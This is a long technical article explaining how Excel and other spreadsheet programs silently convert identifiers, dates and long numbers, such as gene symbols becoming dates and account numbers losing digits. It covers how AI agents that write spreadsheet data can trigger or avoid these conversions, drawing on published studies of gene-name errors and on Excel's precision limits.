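# Automatic type conversion of identifiers, dates and numbers when AI agents write spreadsheet data

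## How a cell stores a value and where an agent can change it

Spreadsheet programs such as Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets guess whether each value they receive is a number, a date or text. This saves work when someone types in a budget, but it can damage identifiers, which are strings that name something and are never used in arithmetic, even if they consist entirely of digits. For example, a postal code can lose its leading zero, and a gene symbol can turn into a date. This unrequested change of type is called type coercion.

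These conversions are decades old, but they matter again because AI agents now import files and fill in workbooks for people. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. OpenAI released an Excel add-in as a beta in March 2026 and opened it to all its plans two months later, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). Anthropic and Microsoft also have agents that work inside Excel. All of these agents put values into the same kind of cell that people type into.

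### A test record in Excel

A CSV file (short for comma-separated values) is plain text, with one line for each row and a comma between values. Suppose one line holds a postal code, a gene symbol, the identifier of a DNA clone, an account number, a date and an amount:

`02134,SEPT2,2310009E13,348555896224571969,03/04/2026,1.234`

This line is the test record. If someone double-clicks the file in 2026 on a computer with US regional settings and accepts Excel's defaults, Excel fills the row with six numbers.

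| Text in the file | Meaning | Value Excel stores | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02134 | postal code | 2134 | 2134 |
| SEPT2 | gene symbol | 46267 | 2-Sep |
| 2310009E13 | clone identifier | 23100090000000000000 | 2.31E+19 |
| 348555896224571969 | account number | 348555896224571000 | 3.48556E+17 |
| 03/04/2026 | date | 46085 | 3/4/2026 |
| 1.234 | amount | 1.234 | 1.234 |

Four of these results come from Excel's default conversions, which Microsoft describes in *Set automatic data conversions*. Excel drops leading zeros, reads a string of letters and digits without spaces, such as JAN1, as a date, reads digits around the letter E as scientific notation, and keeps only the first 15 digits of a longer number. The same rules apply when a person types, pastes, or runs find and replace, but they do not directly affect data that comes in through Power Query, Excel's separate import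 tool.

The date and the amount depend on the locale, the regional setting that fixes the decimal separator, thousands separator and order of day and month. Excel reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March under US settings and as 3 April, stored as 46115, under British settings. Where a period separates thousands, as in Germany, it reads 1.234 as one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. The two values that look safe in the table are therefore safe only if the file's author and reader share a locale.

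Excel has to infer the type of each value in a CSV file because the file does not record types. Shafranovich (2005) noted in *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* that the format was very common but had never been formally documented. The later data model of the W3C, the web's standards body, defines no way to embed metadata in a CSV file other than column titles, so a column can be titled "Postal code" but not marked as text. Excel therefore uses its own default settings to interpret each column, as Microsoft's *Import or export text (.txt or .csv) files* explains. Dyota, who writes about data migration, warns that Excel converts values even when they are fully quoted.

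### What the cell holds and what the screen shows

After the import, each cell has a stored value, which the workbook file will contain, and a number format, which controls how a stored number is displayed. Most confusion about converted data comes from mistaking one for the other.

An .xlsx workbook is a compressed bundle of XML files, and each filled cell is one element in them. The format's reference text, which docx4java's *c (Cell)* reproduces, keeps the address, the value, the type, the style and any formula apart. The converted gene symbol, in the second column, might look like this:

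`<c r="B1" s="1"><v>46267</v></c>`

Here `r` is the address, `s` points to a style record that includes the number format (day and abbreviated month), and `v` is the value. The element names no type, and the default type is number. Had the symbol survived as text, the cell could look like this:

`<c r="B1" t="inlineStr"><is><t>SEPT2</t></is></c>`

The converted cell no longer contains the text SEPT2, so changing the cell's format cannot bring it back.

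Besides numbers, a cell can hold a boolean (true or false), an error or a string. docx4java's *ST_CellType (Cell Type)* lists three variants of string, which differ in where the file stores the text. The file stores a formula in a separate element beside its last calculated result, not as a cell type of its own, so a program that reads the cell may get either the formula or the result, depending on which it retrieves.

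Excel ordinarily writes a date as a plain number with a date format applied, although Microsoft's *CellValues Enum* lists a date type, available only since Office 2010. The number, called the date serial number, counts days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. Microsoft's *Date systems in Excel* gives 40729 for 5 July 2011, so 2 September 2026, which is 5,538 days later, is 46267. SEPT2 contains no year, so Excel supplies the current one. The same file would therefore produce 46267 if opened in 2026 and 46632 if opened in 2027.

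Code that does this arithmetic itself can get dates wrong in two ways. Excel counts 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. The error goes back to the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, according to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*. A correct calendar count therefore gives 46266, one less than Excel's number for the same September day. Workbooks from early Mac versions may start their count in 1904, which gives that day the number 44805. Confusing the two systems moves every date by 1,462 days, or four years and a day.

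Number formats can make a damaged value look correct. With the custom format 00000, a cell that holds 2134 shows 02134. Microsoft's *Keeping leading zeros and large numbers* recommends this only for workbooks that no other program uses as a data source. Another program would read the stored value, 2134. The format also pads every shorter number to five digits, even if the original had no leading zeros.

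The Text format, which the file records as "@", changes how a cell looks and also makes Excel keep later entries as text. Microsoft notes that it doesn't fix numbers already there. If an agent finds the account number in scientific notation and sets the column to Text, the cell will show 348555896224571000, with the last three digits still wrong.

The display overwrites the data in one case, when Excel saves a sheet as CSV, because it writes the text shown on the screen instead of the stored value. Excel then writes the account number as 3.48556E+17, which keeps only six significant digits of the original eighteen. Someone who opens a CSV file just to look at it and clicks Save before closing it can lose these digits in every row.

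### How an agent reaches the sheet

An agent can edit a workbook without running a spreadsheet program by writing code that uses a library. Anthropic's *XLSX* is a skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent loads into its context for one kind of task. It directs the agent to two Python libraries, openpyxl for formulas and formatting and pandas for moving data in bulk. If the workbook contains formulas, the agent must then use LibreOffice, a free office suite, to recalculate them and rewrite the file.

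Other agents send commands to a spreadsheet program that is already open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* describes a sidebar from which ChatGPT edits the sheet, and how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can change values and formats in an open Excel workbook. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* describes a similar add-in. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Copilot has an editing mode that changes the workbook directly, using Excel's built-in features.

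An agent edits a cloud spreadsheet through the provider's programming interface. It does this with a tool call, a structured request, usually in JSON, that a language model generates to make software act. Google runs an MCP server for Sheets, a program that offers such tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. One tool in Google's *MCP Reference*, `update_values`, takes a grid of booleans, strings and numbers and sets a whole range at once. Another can update individual cells, paste delimited text or split a column of text into several.

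An agent that controls the screen can also click into a cell and type or paste, and Excel applies the same rules to that data as when a person enters it. Codex has such a mode, called Computer Use, though OpenAI describes it as an optional way to open Excel and start the add-in.

Finally, the agent may write a CSV file instead of a spreadsheet and report that the job is done before a person opens the file. Even if the CSV is entirely correct, opening it in a spreadsheet program can convert its values to the six numbers in the table above.

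The user does not always know which of these the agent used. OpenAI cautions that Codex may not control Excel directly for every spreadsheet request. An agent given the same instruction twice could therefore use different software each time, with different rules for guessing a value's type.

### Four points where a value can change

A value can change type at four points between the source and the finished sheet: when the agent reads the source, when it passes the value in a tool call, when the value is written to the cell, and when the file is later opened. The postal code 02134 could lose its leading zero at any of these points.

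A value can first change when the agent reads the file. Many file readers perform type inference, which means they guess the type of a column or cell from its contents. A reader may treat a column of postal codes as whole numbers and change 02134 to 2134 before the language model receives it.

In a tool call, whether a value is text or a number can depend on quotation marks. JSON treats "02134" as a string and 2134 as a number, and it does not allow a number to begin with a zero, so a model that leaves out the quotation marks must also leave out the zero. The receiving tool may not reject the number. Google's `update_values`, for example, accepts both strings and numbers. Agents that write a script avoid part of this risk, since the script can move values between files without the model copying them. Long account numbers in particular are safer if the script never converts them to a numeric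 type.

The call an agent uses to write a value affects what the sheet stores. Some calls use entry parsing, which interprets the string as if a person had typed it into the cell, so "02134" loses its leading zero even though the agent sent it correctly. A typed write specifies the type along with the value, so the software doesn't have to infer it.

Conversion when a file is opened later is mainly a problem with CSV files. An .xlsx file records the type of each cell, so a text cell containing 02134 is still text when someone reopens the workbook. A CSV file doesn't record types, so any program that opens it may convert 02134 to the number 2134. Even if a workbook is correct, exporting it to CSV for a colleague can bring the problem back when the colleague opens the file.

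Later steps cannot restore data lost in earlier ones. If the file reader has already removed the leading zero, a typed write will store the string "2134" exactly, and the cell will match what the agent sent. The missing zero can be detected only by comparing the cell with the source text.

### Why the damage is easy to miss

A converted value is valid, so Excel shows no error. The number 46267 with a date format is exactly what Excel would store if somebody had meant the second of September. Automatic checks tend to look for other problems. The recalculation step in Anthropic's skill file, for example, counts formula errors such as #NAME?, so it would pass a postal code that had lost its leading zero. The skill file's instructions include a warning that a spreadsheet without errors can still contain wrong numbers.

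Some conversion errors are hard to see on screen. A person who knows the data may notice "2-Sep" in a column of gene symbols, but errors in the last two values of the test record are harder to spot. On a British computer the date appears as 03/04/2026 whether its author meant 3 April or 4 March, and on a German one the amount can still appear as 1.234 after it has become a thousand times larger. Sometimes only part of a column changes. Ablebits' *Converting CSV to Excel*, a guide from a maker of Excel add-ins, describes what happens when a file's date order differs from the computer's. Excel swaps day and month wherever the result is a possible date and leaves the rest as text, because a number above 12 can't be a month. Someone who checks only the top few rows may miss this.

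By default, Excel shows a warning dialog box before it converts data from a CSV file, according to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*. The user can refuse the conversion, but MrExcel's *Prevent Excel From Changing Numbers On Import* points out that the preselected answer is to convert. The box appears only when someone opens a CSV or text file, and MrExcel's *Excel 2024* cautions that typing and pasting produce no warning. It also covers only the four conversions that users can switch off, which do not include full dates with slashes or misread thousands separators.

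The warning's reliability in practice is uncertain. Fifadra (2023), a product manager on the Excel team, announced the current settings in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*. Several users replied that the notice never appears or that Excel still converts data with every option off. Nobody has verified those complaints, and some users may have mistaken a number displayed in scientific notation for a changed value. Fifadra also notes that users cannot disable the conversions while a macro (a script inside the workbook) is running, which matters for automation.

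A dialog box is the wrong protection for an agent because it needs someone at the screen who knows what the data should look like, and code that edits a file through a library never triggers it. Anthropic says Claude for Excel warns before it overwrites existing data, but that warning doesn't apply when an agent fills an empty column. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell users to review the changes afterwards, which is sound advice for a dozen cells, but a worksheet can take 1,048,576 rows from a text file. A clerk typing postal codes by hand would probably notice the first missing zero and stop, whereas an agent can write thousands of rows in one call.

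## Marking the columns that must stay text

Before an agent reads or writes a table, it can decide whether each column holds numbers, dates or text. It can classify most columns by asking whether anyone would add or average the values. If so, as with prices or rainfall, the column should hold numbers. Otherwise, the column probably holds identifiers and should stay text.

Postal codes are the clearest case. Averaging them is meaningless, and the leading zero in 02134 is part of the code. In a file of Californian customers, every postal code begins with 9, so the column looks safe to convert to numbers, but the code of a Boston customer added later would lose its leading zero. Even codes that keep all their digits can cause trouble, because the number 90210 and the text "90210" do not match in an exact lookup. *Escape Excel* (Welsh, Stewart and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a tool that protects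 text files before Excel opens them, describes a similar failure with identifiers padded to a fixed width, such as 001234. Once Excel has dropped the zeros, many database queries fail because the strings no longer match.

Phone numbers also belong in text columns. Many national numbers start with a zero, and international ones start with a plus sign. If Excel stores +442079460000 as a number, it drops the plus sign and may show the remaining twelve digits in scientific notation. In a reply to Fifadra's announcement of Excel's conversion settings, one user described phone numbers that appeared with E+11 although the cells still held every digit. The user said that people copied values out of such files, and that the company had loaded the data into its customer database before anyone noticed that some numbers were cut short.

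Product codes often contain hyphens, which Excel can read as date separators. In *Need Excel to Stop Reformatting Numbers*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, a user was importing more than 1,700 book identifiers such as 00-4, 01-1, 002-5 and 3-536-3. Excel can read 01-1 as 1 January, but 3-536-3 is not a possible date, so a single column can end up with both dates and text. The user had set the column to Text without success, possibly because the import had already converted the values, which the Text format does not restore.

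Most gene symbols and clone identifiers are safe from conversion, but a few resemble dates or numbers even though they contain letters. These are easy to miss because they may be thousands of rows down.

Invoice numbers are identifiers even though adding 1 to the last one gives the next, because nobody adds two invoice numbers together. An amount that an accounting system exports as 000150 looks like an identifier but is a quantity, so it should become 150. The sum of two dates is meaningless, but people sort dates and count the days between them, so dates need a date type and a known order of day and month.

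The string 1/3 is harder because it might be a quantity (one third), a label (the first of three samples) or a date. Only the column's heading or documentation can show which is meant. Welsh and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with old gene names such as 2E4 and 3E2. Their tool leaves these names unprotected because they could be scientific notation in another column.

If a column's meaning remains unclear, text is the safer choice because someone can still convert it to a number later. Converting 02134 to a number drops the leading zero, and nobody can tell from 2134 alone whether the original had one.

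### Why Excel converts by default

Keeping everything as text would break calculations. Excel's SUM function skips text in a range, so a column of prices stored as text adds up to zero, with no error message. Microsoft says Excel removes leading zeros and converts large numbers by default so that formulas and other mathematical operations work on them.

Excel converts entries such as 12/2 to 2 December to make dates easier to enter, according to Microsoft's *Stop automatically changing numbers to dates*. This saves time in an expenses sheet but damages a list of part numbers, because Excel applies the rule based only on the characters entered.

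### Excel's conversion rules

The table gives examples of the rules that can damage an identifier. Most come from Welsh and colleagues' list of strings that Excel converted on opening a plain text file. They mention 11E9 separately, as the name of a sample on a laboratory plate. JAN1 is Microsoft's example. The stored dates assume US settings and the year 2026.

| Form of the text | Input | Value Excel stores | What the screen shows |
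|---|---|---|---|
| Leading zeros | 00123456 | 123456 | 123456 |
| Digits around an E | 11E9 | 11000000000 | 1.10E+10 |
| Digits around an E | 2610100E13 | 26101000000000000000 | 2.61E+19 |
| Month name joined to a number | JAN1 | 46023 | 1-Jan |
| Month name joined to a number | SEPT7 | 46272 | 7-Sep |
| Fraction | 1/3 | 46025 | 3-Jan |
| Number, space, A or P | 1 A | 0.0416667 (1/24 of a day) | 1:00 AM |
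| Plus sign at the start | ++ stain intensity | an error | #NAME? |

Excel drops all leading zeros from whole numbers, so the identifiers 0123 and 00123 both become 123. Two different records can then end up with the same identifier.

An upper- or lower-case E between digits means "times ten to the power of". This is a particular problem in laboratories, where people name a sample by plate number, row letter and column number. Excel leaves 11A9 (plate 11, row A, column 9) alone but turns 11E9, four rows down, into eleven billion. Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues worked out how many samples this affects in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), the first published account of these errors in gene data. A standard plate has 8 rows of 12 wells, so row E holds 12.5 percent of the samples. On a plate with 384 wells, the share is 6.25 percent. If the list runs row by row, the first 48 samples of a standard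 plate are unaffected, and someone who checks only those will conclude that the column is safe.

The clone identifier in the test record, 2310009E13, follows the same rule. Excel reads it as 2,310,009 × 10^13, or 2.310009 × 10^19, and shows 2.31E+19. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) gives the result as 2.31E+13, a million times too small, because it moves the decimal point six places but keeps the original exponent, 13. Searching a damaged file for 2.31E+13 will therefore not find this clone. The error goes back to Zeeberg and colleagues, and Welsh and colleagues repeat it in their introduction, although their own table gives the correct size for a similar identifier, 2610100E13.

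Even the correct number may match more than one identifier. The strings 2610100E13 and 0261010E14 have the same form, seven digits, an E and two digits, and both become 26101000000000000000.

The rule for month names covers abbreviations and full names, so SEPT7, DEC1, OCT4 and MARCH3 are all at risk. It also depends on the language of the software, so a list of English month names would miss some identifiers. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found the human gene AGO2 displayed as Aug-02 in a few published files, possibly because someone had used Excel in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. They also found MEI1 as May-01, which fits the Dutch *mei*, and TAMM41 as Jan-41, which fits the Finnish *tammikuu*.

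Excel can turn almost any pair of small numbers joined by a slash or hyphen into a date, according to Microsoft's *Text or number converted to unintended number format in Excel*, an older support article. With British settings, 1/3 becomes 1 March instead of 3 January. To enter one third, a user has to type a zero and a space first, as in 0 1/3. Microsoft also lists 11-53 and 1/47 as entries that need an apostrophe in front, presumably because Excel would read them as a month and a year.

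A spreadsheet can read a value with a colon as a time, so the ratio 16:9 becomes 4:09 p.m. It can also read a number followed by a space and the letter A or P as a time, so in a series of labels such as 1 A, 1 B and 1 C, only 1 A changes.

Finally, Excel treats text that begins with an equals sign, and often text that begins with a plus or minus sign, as a formula. Welsh and colleagues give the example of "++ stain intensity", which described how strongly a tissue sample had taken up a dye. Excel shows the error #NAME? instead, so this conversion is at least visible, unlike the others in the table.

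These rules differ between programs and change over time. When Ziemann and colleagues tried Google Sheets for their 2016 paper, it converted no gene names, whether typed or pasted. Abeysooriya and colleagues repeated the test in June 2021 with eleven strings, and Google Sheets converted gene names to dates whether they opened them from a text file, pasted them or typed them. Excel did the same. LibreOffice 6.4 and Gnumeric, another free spreadsheet program, converted none. SEPT7 could therefore stay text when an agent prepares a CSV file in LibreOffice, then become a date when the user opens the same file in Excel.

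### How often published gene lists contain converted names

Geneticists have measured this problem on a large scale. A program can check a column against their official lists of gene names, and journals publish many of their spreadsheets as supplementary files.

Zeeberg and colleagues found the errors by accident while testing two programs for interpreting gene data. The programs kept returning some names as "unknown", and the researchers traced the cause to Excel. They listed 30 gene names that Excel turns into dates, including DEC1, a tumour suppressor. They also found more than 2,000 identifiers at risk from the E rule among 60,770 clones catalogued by RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Converted names had even reached LocusLink, a curated public database. The researchers did not count damaged files, and they wrote that there was no way to know how many experiments the conversions had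 affected.

Ziemann and colleagues made the first large count twelve years later. They downloaded 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their program treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five known gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and numbers in scientific notation. They checked every flagged file by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6 percent) had at least one converted gene name. In the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive of experimental data, 39.7 percent of the 574 files with gene lists did.

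The paper drew a good deal of attention, and Abeysooriya and colleagues, including Ziemann, expected the errors to decline afterwards. They screened 166,139 open-access genomics articles from 2014 to 2020, of which 11,117 had gene lists in Excel files. They confirmed errors by hand in 3,436 of these, or 30.9 percent. The yearly figure stayed between 28 and 33 percent.

The scans that found 19.6 and 30.9 percent covered different journals, and the newer one also counted five-digit numbers, which are date serial numbers without their date format. The newer scan already gives 30.1 and 32.9 percent for 2014 and 2015, before the earlier paper appeared, so the rise does not mean that researchers became more careless. The five-digit numbers arise when Excel turns a gene name into a date and someone then changes the column's format to number or text. An agent that tries to fix a column of dates by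 setting it to Text would produce the same error.

The five-digit numbers seem to explain less than half of the difference between the scans, although Abeysooriya and colleagues argue that they are common enough to account for it. In their subset of 2,160 damaged files, 15.7 percent had this type of error. Removing the same share of the affected papers would lower the rate from 30.9 to about 26 percent, still well above the other scan's 19.6 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the choice of articles, and perhaps from other changes in the program. Only four files in the subset contained names that had become numbers in scientific notation.

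All these percentages refer to papers that had a gene list in Excel, and a single wrong name is enough for a paper to count as affected. Affected papers make up about 2 percent of all the genomics articles in the newer scan. The share of damaged names is smaller still. Welsh and colleagues found in March 2017 that Excel converted 34 of 59,726 human gene names and 29 of 68,260 mouse gene names, roughly one in 2,000. However, a table of every human gene includes all 34, which helps explain how so few names can damage so many files. Checking a sample of rows offers little protection, because a random sample of 100 rows from such a table would contain none of the 34 about 94 percent of the time.

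Gene names in other species are vulnerable too. Abeysooriya and colleagues imported the gene names of 527 animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms into Excel, which turned 1,544 names from 104 of the 527 into dates. Most of these names belonged to vertebrates, but every group had some.

*Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) gives a later and much smaller count. Of the 81 files with gene symbols that 11 journals published in June 2022, 28 (34.6 percent) contained date errors. Half of the 81 files came from *Nature Communications*, so the figure is a poor guide to the field as a whole. Koh and colleagues also put the number of affected articles at about 50 to 100 a month, citing reports from an automatic monthly scan of new articles that Abeysooriya and colleagues had set up.

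Researchers disagree about how much harm the errors do. Some have argued that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, since a few lost names among thousands seldom change the overall picture. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that the errors are a symptom of a larger problem, which is that spreadsheets let mistakes enter large files unnoticed. Koh and colleagues looked up what the human genes with vulnerable names do and found that many take part in cell division and protein tagging. An analysis that loses these names could miss those processes. The risk is plausible, but they did not show that it had changed the result of any published study. The damage is clearest where nothing else in the file identifies the gene. Ziemann and colleagues found 166 such files among the 987 they had confirmed as damaged.

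### From researchers' files to AI agents

None of these studies measured AI agents. The files date from 2022 or earlier, before today's agents worked inside Excel, so the errors almost certainly come from people using spreadsheet programs. The percentages are therefore not an estimate of how often agents damage identifiers. Agents might damage fewer, because they can write text cells through a library without any conversion, or more, because they can repeat one bad choice across a hundred files before anyone checks.

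The scans also cannot show which step caused an error, because a published workbook contains the converted name but no record of whether someone opened a text file, pasted a column or typed the value. Some cases involve more than one step. In one file, Abeysooriya and colleagues found dates such as Feb-97, Aug-97 and Nov-97 where the neighbouring columns indicated MARCH, SEPT and DEC genes. They gave no cause, but the pattern fits a move between Excel's two date systems, which are 1,462 days apart. If Excel had read MARCH1 as March 2001 and stored the first of the month, the shift would produce 28 February 1997.

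The set of strings at risk does carry over to agents, because Excel converts SEPT2 in a CSV file regardless of who wrote it. The scans also suggest that expertise is a weak safeguard. The researchers knew the genes they were writing about, and reviewers and editors could have looked at the files, yet thousands of papers were published with the errors.

Agents may also read data that a spreadsheet has already converted. An agent that gathers gene lists from published papers will sometimes find 2-Sep or a five-digit number where a gene symbol should be. If it copies that value exactly, a comparison with the source won't reveal the error.

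### Renaming the genes

As one remedy, the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves human gene names, changed every human gene symbol that Excel turns into a date. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, MARCH1 became MARCHF1, and SEPT2, the symbol in the test record, became SEPTIN2. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, said in 2020 that it had renamed 27 genes within a year, according to Engadget's *Scientists rename genes because Microsoft Excel reads them as dates*.

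The committee is reluctant to do this. In *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, Bruford, Braschi and colleagues explain that stable symbols are now a priority because doctors and patients, as well as researchers, use them. They make an exception for symbols that interfere with handling data. They also advise authors to quote each gene's permanent identifier, such as HGNC:1097 for BRAF. A string of that form does not resemble a number or date, so Excel should leave it unchanged. A second column with these identifiers would let a reader work out which gene a damaged symbol stood for.

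Koh and colleagues noted in 2022 that most published gene data still had the old names, so an agent that works with an older file will encounter names like SEPT1 and MARCH1. The change also left the gene names of many species as they were. According to Abeysooriya and colleagues, zebrafish, fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis* still had vulnerable names in 2021. The change also doesn't protect names that contain a month abbreviation from another language, such as the *ago* in AGO2.

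Few other fields could copy the committee's remedy of renaming 27 genes. A company that receives part numbers from hundreds of suppliers has to use them as written, and the same is true of postal codes.

### Switching the conversions off

Zeeberg and colleagues had instead asked in 2004 for Excel to be changed so that it would convert names to dates and numbers only if the user chose to. Microsoft took eighteen years to offer any settings for turning conversion off, and it kept conversion on by default.

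In Microsoft's *Control data conversions in Excel*, Fifadra (2022) announced the first version of these settings for people who test early releases of Excel for Windows. It let them turn off the conversion of leading zeros, long numbers and digits around an E. The switch for dates, which geneticists needed most, arrived with the general release for Windows and Mac in October 2023. Fifadra wrote that the defaults would not change, so someone who has never opened the settings still gets every conversion. All the gene-name counts above predate the date switch, so they don't show whether it has helped.

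When a switch is off, Excel stores the values it covers as text. The switch for dates covers only letters and digits that run together, such as JAN1. Microsoft warns that Excel may still treat JAN 1 and JAN-1 as dates. None of the switches is described as covering fractions, times or text that looks like a formula, so Excel may still misread 1/3, 1 A and "++ stain intensity".

The switches also apply to the whole program, not to individual columns. Suppose a laboratory file has clone identifiers in one column and measurements such as 123E5 in another. Turning off the E conversion protects the identifiers, but it also stores the measurements as text, and Microsoft cautions that calculations may then not work. One switch cannot suit both columns, because people would add or average the measurements but not the identifiers.

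The switches are stored in the user's copy of Excel, not in the file, so an agent that writes a CSV file cannot know how the recipient has set them. Fifadra also notes that Excel may mark the protected values with a green triangle and the message "Number stored as text". Postal codes are meant to be stored as text, and converting the column to numbers to clear the warning will remove their leading zeros.

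Formatting the cells as Text before the data arrives is more selective. Abeysooriya and colleagues found that this prevented date conversion in Excel and Google Sheets when they pasted or typed gene names. But Zeeberg and colleagues reported in 2004 that Excel still converted names pasted from Microsoft Word unless the user also chose to paste as text. Formatting also can't protect a CSV file opened with a double-click, because there are no cells to format beforehand.

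Welsh and colleagues built Escape Excel to address that problem. The tool searches a text file for risky values and wraps each one in a small formula, such as `="SEPT1"`, whose result is the original text. An apostrophe in front of the value works when someone types into a cell, but would show up as an extra character after the import. Some Excel features do not work on the formulas until the user has pasted the results back as plain values. Any other program will read the equals sign and quotation marks as part of the data, so the method suits only files that will be imported into Excel.

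The four switches also don't apply to imports through Power Query, which has its own data type settings. The person or agent setting up the import still has to mark the column as text.

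## Keeping every digit of long identification numbers

A damaged account number is harder to spot than a gene symbol that has become a date, because its length can stay the same while only its last few digits change.

Long identification numbers can lose digits because of two separate limits. Excel keeps only the first 15 digits of a longer number that someone enters. Excel, JavaScript and much other data software also store numbers as doubles, a 64-bit format that can hold every whole number up to 9,007,199,254,740,992 but only some of the larger ones. An agent can lose digits to this second limit before it opens a spreadsheet.

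### Excel's 15-digit limit

Excel replaces the digits it drops with zeros, so the account number in the test record, 348555896224571969, became 348555896224571000. The 16-digit card number 4111111111111111 becomes 4111111111111110. According to Microsoft's *Display numbers as credit card numbers*, Excel changes the last digit to zero even with a custom number format that has sixteen places.

Excel cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding. Rounding the account number to 15 digits would give 348555896224572000, a thousand more than the result above. In *numpy float64 changes when writing to excel xlsx*, jmcnamara pasted 1054.4875857854684 into Excel and found 1054.4875857854599 in the saved file. This is the original number cut after its fifteenth digit (1054.48758578546), plus a tiny error from binary storage. A rounded entry would have ended in 547. *Excel floating point arithmetic*,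 from GRID, whose spreadsheet engine imitates Excel, reports the same result for typed numbers, including those typed inside a formula. A formula that compares a cell with 348555896224571969 therefore actually compares it with 348555896224571000, unless the number is in quotation marks.

Microsoft's older support article *Last digits are changed to zeros when you type long numbers* attributes the 15-digit limit to IEEE 754, the standard that defines the double, but this is only part of the explanation. Any decimal number of up to 15 significant digits can be stored in a double and read back with the same digits, so 15 is a safe limit for both fractions and whole numbers. Many longer whole numbers also fit exactly, including 4111111111111111. Excel changes the last digit of that number to zero because of its own rule for entries.

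Users who switch off the conversion of long numbers can still lose digits later. Microsoft warns that converting the stored text to a numerical format such as Currency always cuts it to 15 digits.

### What a double can hold

A double uses one of its 64 bits for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits of the number. The first binary digit is always 1, so the format doesn't store it, which gives 53 digits of precision. A double can therefore store every whole number up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, exactly. The first it can't store is 2^53 + 1, as TechEmpower explains. From 2^53 to 2^54 it can store only even numbers, then only multiples of four, and the gap keeps doubling at each power of two.

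The account number lies between 2^58 and 2^59, where neighbouring doubles are 64 apart. The nearest double is 348555896224571968 (5,446,185,878,508,937 × 2^6), which is one less than the original.

JavaScript prints this double as 348555896224571970. It uses the fewest digits that identify the double and fills the remaining places with zeros. Sixteen digits are too few here, because 348555896224572000 lies exactly halfway between two doubles and would convert to the other one. JavaScript therefore uses seventeen digits and a zero. Different programs can show the same stored number with two different endings, neither of which matches the original number.

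| Step | Account number | Card number |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 348555896224571969 | 4111111111111111 |
| Nearest double | 348555896224571968 | 4111111111111111 |
| JavaScript prints the double | 348555896224571970 | 4111111111111111 |
| Someone enters the number in Excel | 348555896224571000 | 4111111111111110 |

The card number is below 2^53, so software that uses doubles leaves it intact, but Excel still changes its last digit.

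Both limits affect the account number when someone enters it in Excel. Excel first cuts it to 348555896224571000, then stores it as the nearest double, 348555896224571008. Excel displays at most 15 significant digits, so the user sees 000 at the end, but another program that reads the workbook and prints the number in full may show 008.

### Long numbers that a library writes

Excel's entry rule applies to what someone types or pastes, but an agent that uses a library writes the number directly to the file. Sources disagree about how many digits Excel keeps in that case. Aspose's *Specifying significant digits to be stored in Excel file*, part of the documentation for a commercial library, states that Excel stores only 15 digits, while the library writes 17 by default.

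Files saved by Excel contradict this. When GRID added 0.0000000000005 to 3300 in a formula, Excel displayed 3300 but saved 3300.0000000000005, which has 17 significant digits. In *Can anyone explain this behaviour?*, RedNectar (2025) asked why a calculation failed on a value that Excel displayed as 49. Another user repeated the sum and found 49.000000000000007 in the saved file. According to a forum answer in *Numbers stored in .XML file*, the extra digits are there because a program needs 17 significant digits to restore any double exactly.

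Excel also seems to keep the full double when a value bypasses the entry rule. When GRID typed 2.000000000000014 into a cell, Excel saved 2.0000000000000102, but when GRID set the same value through Excel's automation interface, Excel saved the full double, 2.0000000000000142. JoeUser2004, who also replied to RedNectar, says that Power Query and VBA, Excel's macro language, can put such numbers into a sheet without loss.

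Unlike the entry rule, Excel's display rounds numbers to 15 digits. If a library has written the account number as a number, Excel should therefore show 348555896224572000, whereas typing it gives 348555896224571000. This is an inference, because GRID and the forum users tested fractions, not long whole numbers. If it is right, an ending of 571000 suggests that the number was entered in Excel, 572000 that Excel is displaying a stored double, and 571970 that the number came from a JavaScript program.

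Keeping the full double is of limited use for identifiers. The double nearest to the account number is off by one. The card number is correct in the file, but Excel shows its last digit as zero and exports it to CSV that way. Opening the cell for editing and pressing Enter would presumably lose the digit too, because Excel would treat the displayed number as a new entry.

An agent that checks its work by reading the file back can also miss the damage. An .xlsx file stores numbers as decimal text, so a Python program could write all 18 digits of an account number and read them back correctly. Excel would still convert the number to a double on opening the file, and the user would see a different number. Storing the account number as text prevents this conversion.

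### When different identifiers become the same

Losing digits can make different identifiers equal. Excel's entry rule turns every number from 348555896224571000 to 348555896224571999 into 348555896224571000, so a thousand consecutive account numbers become the same. Conversion to doubles merges fewer, because about 64 consecutive whole numbers share each double in this range. The account number shares its double with the other whole numbers from 348555896224571937 to 348555896224571999, 63 in all. The doubles on either side each represent 65 whole numbers, because the numbers exactly halfway between round to them.

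| Length of identifier | Consecutive numbers that become one when entered in Excel | Consecutive numbers that share a double, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | 10 | 1 up to 2^53, then 2 |
| 17 digits | 100 | 2 to 16 |
| 18 digits | 1,000 | 16 to 128 |
| 19 digits | 10,000 | 128 to 2,048 |

Excel keeps only the first 15 digits of a number and replaces the rest with zeros, so different identification numbers can become identical. The risk depends on how an organisation assigns them. Among a million 18-digit numbers chosen at random, the chance that any two become identical is about 1 in 1,800. If a bank numbers its accounts in sequence, nearly all of them will share their first 15 digits with others. An agent that then removes rows with duplicate account numbers could delete the records of 999 out of every thousand customers.

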